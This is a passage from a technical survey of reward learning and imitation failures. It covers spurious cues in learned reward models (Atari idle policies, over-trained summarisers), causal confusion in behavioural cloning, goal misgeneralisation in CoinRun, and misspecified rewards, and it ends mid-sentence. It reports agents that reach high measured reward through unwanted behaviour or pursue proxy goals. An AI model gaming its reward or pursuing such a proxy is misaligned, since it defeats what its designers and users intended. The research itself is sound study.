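In many Atari games, good players survive longer, so a reward model may treat time as a spurious cue and assign a little reward to every step that passes. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, looked for this fault in rewards fitted to rankings of 12 mediocre recordings per game. Their method samples many reward functions that agree with the rankings and averages their predictions. For the shooting game Beam Rider, the averaged predictions correctly ordered four players by skill. But the better players' games also lasted longer, so the researchers added a policy that did nothing, which never scored a point but survived until the simulator timed out.

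| Policy in Beam Rider | Steps survived | True score | Predicted reward | Predicted reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four players | 2,965 | 2,587 | 57.6 | 0.019 |
| Doing nothing | 99,994 | 0 | 102.5 | 0.001 |

The model gave the idle policy about a nineteenth of the good player's reward per step, so its per-step predictions separated the two well. But the idle policy lasted 34 times as long, so its total predicted reward was higher. A similar fault appeared in Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. A policy that never released the ball scored nothing in the game, yet its predicted reward was 41.2, compared with 13.9 for the best of four partly trained players.

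However, Brown and colleagues wrote these idle policies themselves, and no agent learned them. The agents they trained on the learned rewards played well, averaging about 5,500 points in Beam Rider and 390 in Breakout, compared with 1,332 and 32 for the best recordings. A reward model can therefore contain a serious loophole that an agent never finds in a particular training run.

The sampled reward functions gave some warning of the fault. In Beam Rider, 5% of them put the idle policy's total at −1,557 or lower. In Breakout, though, the same check gave 1.0 for the idle policy and −370 for an agent that played very well, so the good agent looked more suspect. The researchers corrected the Breakout reward by adding two recordings, one from the idle policy ranked below the original 12 and one from the good agent ranked above them. The idle policy's predicted reward then fell to −5.0.

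Stiennon and colleagues found similar cues in text. They tested two reward models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, on pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be clearly better. Some pairs summarised posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories, generally without asking for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to these summaries should make them worse, but the smaller model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time, probably because many other Reddit posts ask for advice and good summaries of them often end with such a question. The larger model made this mistake in only a quarter of cases. But in another test, the larger model scored a title written twice above the same title written once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

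Length is harder to classify because it was partly a sign of quality and partly a substitute for it. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 66% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, both figures were 89%. The model thus gave too much weight to length. But a longer summary can also cover more of the post, which labellers had good reason to value, so removing length from the model's inputs, even if that were possible, would have removed useful information.

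### Labels that carried mistakes or advice

For some runs, Ibarz and colleagues replaced the program's labels with labels from hired people and told them to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. The labellers nevertheless seem to have tried to guide the agent. In games that required a lot of exploration, they preferred clips where the agent appeared to explore in particular directions. This produced what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour.

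Such labels are natural, since a teacher who wants a student to reach a door will praise a step towards it. But the reward model turns that praise into a reward for being in a certain kind of situation, and the agent can collect the reward without ever going through the door. Similar labels had worked in Enduro, where an agent that keeps collecting the reward for progress ends up passing cars.

Other labels reflected goals that differed from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge, people penalised the character's death, which the score does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball past, because the restart offered an easy hit.

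Whether these were errors depends on the aim. If a person cared about keeping the character alive, a cautious agent was partly what they asked for. Ibarz and colleagues measured success by the game score, so any difference between the person's goal and the score counted as failure. Their results with human labellers are therefore a poor guide to how satisfied those labellers would have been.

Ibarz and colleagues also estimated that 5–10% of human labels were plain mistakes, and tested the effect by making their program give wrong answers at controlled rates. Errors at that level had little effect in most games but significantly harmed performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Few clips of that game contain any points, so most comparisons are ties and the reward model depends on a small number of informative labels. The poor result with human labels in that game therefore had at least two causes,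 the penalty for dying and the random mistakes, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Even when a program labels clips correctly, each label shows only which of two clips is better, so 10 points against 11 gets the same label as 10 against 100. In Seaquest, a player commands a submarine that must collect divers and bring them to the surface. The agents never learned to surface, and their scores suffered. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to the comparisons, which didn't show how much more a full load of rescued divers was worth than shooting enemies. They had also replaced the normal end of each game with a small penalty, which an agent could make up for by staying underwater and shooting enemies for longer.

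### Summaries that got worse with more training

The most systematic early report concerns the strength of training. Like other language models, Stiennon and colleagues' summariser was penalised for diverging from the model it started from. The researchers trained several versions with different penalties on the same reward model. This reward model was earlier than those described above and was fitted to about 47,000 comparisons. Labellers then compared each version's summaries with summaries written by people.

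With a strong penalty, training improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened and the model drifted further, predicted quality kept rising while labellers' approval levelled off and then fell. With the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference, so higher scores went with worse summaries. Such a reward model is less useful than random scores, because training on it makes the policy worse.

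Stiennon and colleagues attribute the decline to the reward model's limited capacity and to the fairly narrow range of summaries that people had compared. That would make it a gap in coverage, as with Pong. The approval curve alone does not show which features of the text the model exploited, and a spurious cue could have contributed, as could noise. Pairs of labellers agreed on around 70% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only on human-written examples, but on about 60% (an imprecise estimate) when both came from the final trained model.

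The same experiment shows that the method can work well within limits. Labellers preferred summaries from the final version of the larger model, which used a moderate penalty, to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after adjustment for length. The decline is not limited to learned rewards. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference text, quality peaked earlier and at a lower level than with their reward models.

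### How much weight the reports can bear

The cases show that the failure occurs in quite different settings and does not require careless people or a shortage of labels.

| Case | Reported by | Comparisons | Who labelled | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless rallies in Pong | Christiano and colleagues | 5,000 | Program | Gap in coverage |
| Apparent grasping | OpenAI | Not reported | People | Misled judges |
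| Frozen reward models | Ibarz and colleagues | 6,800 | Program | Gap in coverage |
| Reward pits | Ibarz and colleagues | Up to 6,800 | People | Labels used as advice |
| Idle play in Beam Rider | Brown and colleagues | 66 | Program | Spurious cue |
| TrashBot | Javed and colleagues | 3 | A researcher | Spurious cue |
| Reacher's unseen region | Javed and colleagues | 5 | Program | Gap in coverage |
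| Over-trained summaries | Stiennon and colleagues | About 47,000 | People | Probably a gap in coverage |

These reports give little evidence of how often such failures happen. OpenAI doesn't say how many robots learned the gripper trick, and Christiano and colleagues say only that the endless rallies happened "sometimes". Ibarz and colleagues come closest to giving a rate, reporting severe failures in three of nine games. But those were the three games that they had added to the usual set because exploration in them is difficult, so we can't infer much about other tasks from that proportion.

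Researchers also built some examples to display the problem. Javed and colleagues and Brown and colleagues presented methods for handling uncertainty about rewards, so they chose tasks in which the comparisons left much uncertain. But researchers noticed most of these failures because they could check the agent against a game score or another known reward. Someone customising an agent for a new task has no such check, so many failures in practice may go unrecorded. The published cases could therefore overstate or understate how often learned rewards go wrong.

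A few experiments tested possible causes by changing one thing at a time. Christiano and colleagues compared labels collected early with labels collected throughout training, and Ibarz and colleagues varied the rate of labelling mistakes. These comparisons show that timing and noise can matter, but not which features the faulty rewards relied on. Most of the other cases had several possible causes at once. TrashBot, for example, had a spurious cue, only three comparisons and a learning algorithm that may have got stuck, and fixing any one of these might have prevented the failure.

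Tien and colleagues described the evidence up to 2022 as anecdotal and noted that nobody had systematically studied causal confusion in learned rewards. They then varied its suspected causes separately in experiments on simulated robots.

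## Causal confusion in behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning

*Causal confusion* occurs when a learner relies on correlates of what it should predict instead of the causes. The idea comes from research on policies, and researchers only later applied it to learned rewards. Much of that early research concerns *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict an expert's actions from observations. A causally confused policy can perform badly when it acts, even if it predicts the expert's actions almost perfectly on recorded data. A related fault appears in reinforcement learning, even when the designers give the agent the true reward.

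### The brake-light example

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the fault with two hypothetical networks of the same design that learn to drive by copying a person. Network A receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, and network B receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake only when the light is on.

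In the recordings, A's rule is nearly always right, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. On the road, A brakes only if the light is on, but the light comes on only if A brakes, so A does not stop for a pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues treat this kind of failure, where extra information makes the driving worse, as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

Write $X^t$ for the observation at time $t$ and $A^t$ for the driver's action. Some components of $X^t$, such as the pedestrian, cause the action, and the rest are nuisance features. The previous observation and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, influence the present observation. In the example, the links run like this:

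$$\text{light}_t \leftarrow \text{braking}_{t-1} \leftarrow \text{pedestrian}_{t-1} \rightarrow \text{pedestrian}_t \rightarrow \text{braking}_t$$

The light and the present braking are correlated because the pedestrian's presence a moment earlier influenced both, not because the light causes the braking. A variable that influences two others, and so creates a correlation between them, is called a *confounder*. De Haan and colleagues treat $Z^t$, the recent past, as the confounder.

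Once the cloned policy drives, its actions replace the driver's in this chain, and the correlation may no longer hold. The paper represents any such change as an *intervention*, written $do(X^t)$, in which something outside the system sets the observation and removes the arrows leading into it. Ordinary cloning estimates $p(A^t \mid X^t)$, the action that usually goes with an observation in the recordings. A policy that must work under distribution shift needs $p(A^t \mid do(X^t))$, the action the expert would take if the observation were set from outside.

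If someone switches on the brake light while the road is clear, the driver carries on, but a policy that uses the light will brake. Changing any other nuisance feature that a policy depends on will likewise change the policy's action but not the expert's, while changing a true cause that the policy ignores will change only the expert's action. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a policy must therefore use the true causes and nothing else to predict the expert under every intervention.

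### Tests in which extra information did harm

The researchers tested this on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the "confounded" version of each task, the observation included the expert's previous action, which on Atari appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. The "original" version left the Atari images unchanged and, in the other two tasks, replaced the previous action with random noise. Both versions used the same demonstrations and the same network design.

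All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. The original policies approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, but the confounded policies needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy predicted the held-out actions better than the original policy but played worse.

These experiments inserted the misleading feature on purpose. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained some policies with a record of the car's past positions and some without it to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts driving data held back from training, so lower is better.

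| Input | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Giving the policy access to history improved its predictions but nearly halved the distance it drove. The difference in collisions is less certain because the counts varied widely. De Haan and colleagues call these results strong evidence of causal confusion, and the pattern is consistent with that. But Wang and colleagues did not test which part of the history the policy relied on, so the cause is still an inference.

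The score display in Pong is another natural example. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) used behavioural cloning to train one policy on ordinary screens and another on screens with the score masked. The first policy did badly when they hid the score, so it had been using the score to predict the expert's moves. The second could play with the score hidden or visible.

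Both papers found that checking predictions on held-out data, the usual safeguard in supervised learning, does not protect against causal confusion. When Park and colleagues trained a cloned Pong player, its accuracy on held-out demonstrations did not track its score in the game. Held-out demonstrations, like held-out comparisons, share the training data's correlations.

### Copying the previous action

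In both the brake-light example and the Atari tests, the misleading feature reveals the expert's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the *copycat problem*. Suppose a recorded driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action predicts the driver's action correctly at every moment except when the light changes, but on the road it would never set off.

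This is likely when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from its input. Even two consecutive video frames may be enough. Removing the history also removes useful information, because a single frame does not show how fast other cars are moving.

Wen and colleagues looked for copying by cloning experts on six simulated robots, giving each policy its two latest observations. They then trained a separate network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. The clones were more predictable than their experts on all six robots. The squared error of these predictions was about eight times lower for the Hopper clone than for its expert, and almost forty times lower for Humanoid. Clones that exceeded their experts' predictability by more tended to earn lower rewards. Some Half-Cheetah clones never started to move, and a Walker2D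 clone fell because it failed to bend an extended knee. Copying would produce both kinds of failure. However, the comparison covers only six tasks, and the clones' predictability could be partly a result of failure, since a robot that has stopped is easy to predict.

### When the recording leaves out a cause

In the cases so far, the recordings contained everything the expert used. When they do not, even unlimited data may not be enough. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) divides the influences missing from the recordings into those the expert can see and those the expert cannot.

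*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a policy that learns from drone footage of motorway traffic when to accelerate. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver also watched. In a simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1. The drone records $Z$, the driver sees both $Z$ and the tail light $L$, and the right action is 1 if $Z$ and $L$ are equal and 0 otherwise.

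The driver always acts correctly and earns a reward of 1. But $L$ equals $Z$ half the time, whatever the value of $Z$, so the driver's actions look random to someone who sees only $Z$. A clone that sees only $Z$ and perfectly matches how often the driver takes each action will choose between the two actions with equal probability, and earn 0.5 on average. No policy that receives only $Z$ can do better.

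Zhang and colleagues prove that, given a diagram of which variables influence which, cloning is guaranteed to match the expert's reward if and only if some set of recorded inputs blocks every connection between action and reward except the action's own effect. The tail light creates a connection that nothing in the footage can block, because it influences both the driver's action and whether that action is right. If it influenced only the driver's action, positions and speeds would be enough. When the condition fails, imitation is sometimes still possible because of the particular probabilities in the data. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the condition to sequences of decisions.

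Wind can affect an expert's recorded actions without being part of the expert's reasoning. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022), a pilot tries to fly a quadcopter in a straight line on a windy day, and the recording contains its actual movements instead of the intended ones. Suppose the pilot corrects half of any sideways offset at each step, and each gust $u$ pushes for two steps. With $s_t$ for the offset and $a_t$ for the recorded sideways movement,

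$$a_t = -0.5\,s_t + u_t + u_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t.$$

The gust $u_{t-1}$ has already pushed the quadcopter to one side and is still pushing it the same way. When the quadcopter is on the left, the gust therefore tends to be pushing it further left, which hides part of the pilot's correction. If the gusts are independent and equally variable, fitting $a_t$ to $s_t$ gives a coefficient of −0.25 instead of −0.5, however long the recording is. A clone that corrects only a quarter of the offset will typically stray about 41% farther from the line than the pilot in the same wind.

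The remedy, borrowed from economics, uses an *instrument*, a quantity that influences the input but has no connection with the hidden disturbance. The previous offset, $s_{t-1}$, can serve as the instrument here because the gust $u_{t-1}$ had not yet affected it. The learner first predicts the present offset from the previous one and then fits the recorded movement to that prediction. The prediction does not depend on $u_{t-1}$, so the gust averages out, and the coefficient in the example is the correct −0.5.

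Swamy and colleagues extend this method to neural networks. On a simulated lunar lander and two simulated walking robots, their policies matched the expert better than ordinary clones did. With enough data, they nearly reached expert performance on the walking robots. The method assumes that the disturbance adds to the action and that the learner can find a state from before the disturbance began. Longer disturbances require older states, which predict the present less well. The method can also be used to check for hidden noise, which is probably present if the ordinary clone and the corrected policy still differ greatly with plenty of data.

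### Finding the causes, hiding them or asking the expert

When the recording does contain the causes, the problem is to make the policy use them. With $n$ separate features, there are $2^n$ possible sets of causes. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to handle them all. At each training step, they pick a set at random, blank out the other features, and give the network an extra input that indicates which features were kept. This produces one policy for each possible set, and the next step is to find the best.

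One way to find the correct features is to run policies from the family and compare their total rewards per episode. Testing every set of features would take too long, so the search assumes that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount of reward, which leaves $n$ numbers to estimate. On MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the correct features and approached the performance of the original policies after tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, took about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper.

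The alternative is to ask the expert what to do in the states where the family of policies disagrees most. This also worked on MountainCar and Hopper, but not on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

These searches depend on having separate features. For Atari, each image first had to be compressed into 30 or 50 numbers, which reduced performance somewhat. Deliberately mixing the three MountainCar features together lowered the average reward from −137 to −145 with trial episodes and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. Trial episodes also require someone to measure the true reward, and people often use cloning to avoid doing that.

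Other remedies use only the demonstrations. Park and colleagues train a network to represent images with 512 codes, where similar objects tend to share a code. While training the policy, they randomly hide everything with a given code, so the policy can't depend entirely on one object. On 27 Atari games with the previous action on screen, this raised the mean score from 73.2% to 105.6% of human level. The median rose less, from 44.1% to 51.2%, which suggests that a few games account for much of the gain. In a driving test, the success rate on routes with one turn rose from 43% to 70%. The method applies only to images, and it doesn't identify which objects are causes, so it hides those as often as any others.

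Wen and colleagues instead target a feature they suspect of misleading the policy, the expert's previous action. They train a second network to recover this action from the policy's internal representation, and train the policy to prevent this. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove useful information, since the next action is usually similar. They therefore also give the second network the correct next action, so that the policy only has to remove information about the previous action that the next action doesn't provide. This improved cloning without any interaction with the environment, but the designer has to know the misleading feature beforehand.

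The most general remedy is to collect new answers from the expert. In DAgger, a method from 2011, the cloned policy acts, the expert says what they would have done in the situations it reached, and these answers are added to the training data. If a clone fails to brake because the light is off, the expert's answer contradicts the rule it learned. This requires no list of features, but it can require many answers. In de Haan and colleagues' tests, DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach rewards similar to their own query method's. People also find it hard to choose actions for a vehicle they aren't controlling, and asking them to drive into the clone's mistakes could be dangerous.

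### The dispute over covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute that these failures are causal. They argue that de Haan and colleagues' experiments contain no true confounder, because the learner observes everything that influenced the expert. In that case $p(A \mid X)$ equals $p(A \mid do(X))$, and cloning would recover the expert's policy, given unlimited data that covers every situation and a network flexible enough to represent the policy. Swamy and colleagues agree, and use the causal explanation only for hidden disturbances such as wind.

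On this view, the problem is *covariate shift*, a change in the distribution of a model's inputs between training and use. Feedback makes it worse. If a cloned driver brakes once by mistake, its next input shows that it has been braking, so it keeps braking. If a clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's states, its total error over $T$ steps can grow as fast as $T^2\epsilon$, because one early mistake may lead it into states where it errs from then on. Asking the expert what to do in the states the learner visits can bring this down to about $T\epsilon$. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, this means about one mistake instead of up to 100.

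The right remedy depends on the difficulty of the problem. If the network can represent the expert's policy exactly, Spencer and colleagues recommend more demonstrations. They found that common imitation benchmarks fall into this easy category and plain cloning did very well on them. If the network can't represent the policy and the expert never visits some states that the learner will reach, the learner has to ask the expert what to do there. They suspect that many practical problems lie in between, where the network can't represent the policy exactly but every relevant state appears at least occasionally in the demonstrations. A simulator can then show which states the learner reaches, and training can give more weight to the demonstrations relevant to those states.

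The two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. Recordings of a careful driver almost never show the brake light on while the road is clear and the driver is not braking. Where such combinations are missing, the data do not determine $p(A \mid X)$, and a network that uses the light fits as well as one that uses the road. More varied recordings would solve this, as Spencer and colleagues say, but so would knowing the causes. De Haan and colleagues' results fit both accounts, since some confounded policies caught up when given more demonstrations and others did not within the amounts tested. Spencer and colleagues accept that the causal account matters in practice when a cause is missing from the recordings, because more data of the same kind cannot help.

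The argument resurfaced in November 2026, when Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, reported a new case. They keep a large pretrained robot model fixed and train a small network to correct its actions. Whenever a human operator takes over, the target for the correction is

$$\Delta = a_{\text{human}} - a_{\text{base}},$$

where $a_{\text{base}}$ is the action the large model would have taken. It seems natural to give the small network $a_{\text{base}}$ as an input. The researchers prove that this turns the task into ordinary cloning of the operator: the network can cancel the base action exactly, and what remains to be learned is the operator's whole action. A small network with few examples learns that badly, in the very situations where the large model has already failed.

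In a simulated task, a robot had to place a soft thermal pad on a target. The base model succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding a correction network that did not receive the base action as an input raised the success rate to 95.0%, while adding one that did receive it lowered the rate to 40.0%. Both correction networks increased the pad's average overlap with the target, from 39.3% for the base model to 80.4% without the base action as an input and 50.9% with it.

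This is useful evidence that removing an informative input can help, but it does little to settle the dispute. The base action is part of the target by definition, so the two stay linked in new situations, unlike the brake light and braking. With enough examples and a large enough network, a clone of the operator would also work. The harm comes from giving a small network a harder problem than necessary, which is close to Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis of limited data and limited models.

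The other robotics cases that Guo and colleagues list are more relevant to the older examples. Driving policies that receive the car's speed learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Some general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another, except for asking the expert, which is laborious.

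### The right reward and the wrong goal

Behavioural cloning fails partly because the learner never finds out whether its actions worked. Reinforcement learning provides that information, but an agent trained on a correct reward can still keep its skills in new situations while pursuing a different goal that correlated with the reward in training. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

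In their main experiment, an agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

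The reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level. Training therefore gave the agent no reason to prefer one over the other, and "go right" was probably easier to learn. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomisation reduced it further. CoinRun's standard levels vary widely, but this did not help because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

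Two visible features can also be correlated. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later faced a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because the training reward did not distinguish between colour and shape.

In another maze, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so almost every key was valuable. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agents often collected every key before opening the remaining chests. Collecting keys had correlated with reward in training because it was a step towards opening chests, and the agents kept doing it after extra keys had stopped being useful.

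*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds to the definition the requirement that the agent must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise its failure could reflect a lack of skill. One agent in the paper had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training a partner always showed the way. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalised repeatedly, although its observations included the reward it had just received. Because it was good at following, it did worse than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

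An agent can also cause the change in circumstances itself. In a simple grid game, Shah and colleagues rewarded agents for collecting apples and penalised them for being caught by monsters, which shields could destroy. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around and learned to collect shields. In 200-step episodes, they destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields, so they gathered fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the game without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

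The shields had never earned a reward in themselves, so the training data contained evidence against collecting them for their own sake. This evidence was too weak to change the policy, because the mistaken habit reduced reward only slightly in short episodes. The same paper reports a similar fault without reinforcement learning. The researchers gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. It then asked "What's 6?" when given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns.

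One proposed remedy is to keep training the agent after the situation changes. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised to the correct goal after continuing to train on levels with relocated coins, without any reward information from those levels. That result depends on access to the new situations, which designers may not have before release.

### Exploration and the choice of training examples

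A reinforcement learner can test a suspected cause by acting, but only if it explores situations where the cause and its correlates occur separately. Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, found that many algorithms develop causal confusion when they explore too little, including some with mathematical guarantees of efficient learning. Their method explores to test competing hypotheses about causes, and it avoided causal confusion better than existing methods.

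*Offline* reinforcement learning removes this option, because the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards. The records may still contain a few informative cases. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) built a small traffic game in which an agent queues behind other vehicles at a traffic light. In some versions, a tile in the corner flashed yellow whenever the vehicle in front had stopped. Following the tile instead of the traffic light gave the best action in 98% of the data.

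With the tile present, agents took four times as many training steps to reach the same solution as agents without it. The researchers then showed the network more of the examples where several value estimates disagreed, or where its predictions were worst. This almost eliminated the delay, although the version based on prediction errors gave uneven results. In a maze where the goal was in one corner for 6,000 episodes and elsewhere for 200, this *active sampling* halved the training time but led to a similar final result.

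The gain was larger in Enduro with the previous action on screen, where active sampling raised the highest reward by about 40%. Agents trained with active sampling on 70% of the data also beat ordinary agents trained on the full dataset. This suggests that more recordings of the same kind may help less than better use of the rare ones. But active sampling can't help if the data contain no case that separates the cause from what correlates with it, as in CoinRun when the coin is always on the right.

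Gupta and colleagues tested the displayed action on 20 Atari games before choosing Enduro, and found this kind of confusion in only a few. So a strong correlate does not always mislead a learner, even when researchers insert it for that purpose. These agents learned from rewards as well as actions, so the result may not carry over to cloning.

Recorded data can also omit something that influenced both the actions and the rewards, like the tail light in the drone footage. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) adapts a standard algorithm, the Deep Q-Network, for cases where nobody can rule this out.

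### Errors in a reward that someone wrote

In CoinRun the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. An agent can also faithfully pursue a reward that its designers wrote badly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan et al., 2022) studies this by training agents on nine flawed rewards in four environments and scoring the results with the true reward. It sorts the flaws into three kinds. To illustrate them, suppose a traffic controller's true reward combines short journeys with gentle acceleration, which reduces emissions.

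- *Misweighting*: the written reward contains both aims but gives one of them the wrong importance, for instance by almost ignoring acceleration.
- *Incorrect ontology*: the written reward uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of journey time.
- *Incorrect scope*: the written reward measures the right quantity over too small an area, such as one stretch of road.

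The researchers also varied the agents' capability. In some cases, more capable agents switched abruptly to a different behaviour with a much lower true reward. A flawed reward can therefore look adequate in tests with a weak agent and fail with a stronger one. Better causal understanding would not help such an agent, because the error is in the reward it maximises. The designers have to correct the reward formula, whereas in CoinRun they had to change the levels.

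A reward model learned from comparisons can pick up spurious correlations from recordings, as a cloned policy can. The agent then maximises the resulting reward, as it would a badly written reward formula.

| Method | What it learns | What it can confuse | Where the shift comes from | Is the true reward available to correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | A policy that predicts the expert's actions | The causes of an action with its correlates, such as the previous action | The policy's actions replace the expert's and change what it observes next | Usually not, though some remedies measure it in trial episodes |
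| Reinforcement learning with the true reward | A policy that earns reward | The source of reward with something that accompanies it, such as a coin with the end of the level | New environments, or new states that the agent itself brings about | Yes, but it helps only if training includes situations that separate the two |
| Reward learning from comparisons | A reward model, and then a policy that maximises it | The reasons for people's choices with features that accompany them | Policy training changes the behaviour that the model has to score | No, so corrections have to come from further human judgements |

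## Why comparisons can fit the wrong reward

A reward model can predict people's choices on new pairs almost perfectly, yet an agent trained on it can still do something nobody wanted. Tien and colleagues call this *reward misidentification*. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns per episode, and $\hat J(\pi)$ the average score that the reward model gives it. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy trained on the reward model, and $\pi^*$ the policy trained the same way on the true reward. Misidentification means that the reward model orders nearly all held-out pairs correctly, but $J(\hat\pi)$ is far below $J(\pi^*)$. The definition sets no exact threshold for "nearly all" or "far below".

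A low $J(\hat\pi)$ could also mean that reinforcement learning failed to maximise the learned reward. Tien and colleagues therefore check whether $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ exceeds $\hat J(\pi^*)$. If it does, policy training succeeded and the learned reward is wrong. On Half-Cheetah, with 52,326 comparisons, the reward model instead gave 191 to $\hat\pi$ and 816 to $\pi^*$. It ranked the two policies correctly, so a better learning algorithm might have produced a good runner from the same reward.

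| Term | What goes wrong | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The reward model memorises its training pairs | Poor predictions on held-out pairs |
| Reward misidentification | The reward model fits the recordings but scores other behaviour wrongly | Good predictions on held-out pairs, and a policy with high learned reward but low true reward |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The policy pursues something that correlated with a correct reward | Skilled behaviour in new situations that earns little of the reward used in training |
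| Reward hacking | The agent obtains high measured reward by unwanted behaviour | A high score for behaviour that the designers reject |

A misidentified reward usually leads to reward hacking. Goal misgeneralisation can occur on top of misidentification, because a policy may learn a goal that differs from a reward that was already wrong. OpenAI's gripper, which only appeared to grasp the object, arguably fits the literal definition too, but there the labels were wrong. It is less obvious how correct labels can lead to a wrong reward.

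### How a nuisance feature comes to predict choices

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) describes a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model can predict all these choices from colour alone, so it may later give a small red box a higher reward than a large blue one.

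In one line, the causal graph that Tien and colleagues describe is

$$z \leftarrow p \rightarrow x \rightarrow r \rightarrow \text{choice} \leftarrow \eta, \qquad u \rightarrow r.$$

Here $x$ is a causal feature (size), $z$ a nuisance feature (colour), and $r$ the true reward. The parent $p$ influences both features. It could be a manufacturer that makes its large boxes red and its small ones blue. Colour then predicts the choice because $p$ links it to size, which affects the choice, but repainting a box would not change anyone's preference. Once the size is known, colour adds no information, so a model that used size correctly could ignore colour.

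The people who collect the data can also create a spurious correlation. In another experiment by Hwang and colleagues, a simulated robot pushed objects. The researchers recorded the preferred pushes against a blue background and the worse ones against grey. When they swapped the backgrounds, an ordinary reward model ranked only 23% of pairs correctly.

The hidden feature $u$ affects the true reward but is missing from the reward model's input. For example, suppose some boxes have cracks that the person can see but the robot's sensors miss, and most cracked boxes are blue. Colour then helps to predict which box the person will choose, even when the boxes are the same size. The best-fitting reward model will therefore use colour, however many such comparisons people make.

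The last element, $\eta$, covers mistakes and biases in the labels. Random mistakes do not favour red or blue, but they make it harder to tell a correct reward from one that is nearly as accurate. A systematic bias does more harm. If people tend to choose the red box when two boxes are the same size, colour influences the labels directly, and the reward model will learn the preference for red too.

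### The box example in numbers

Let size be 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, and let colour be 1 for red and 0 for blue. The reward model is

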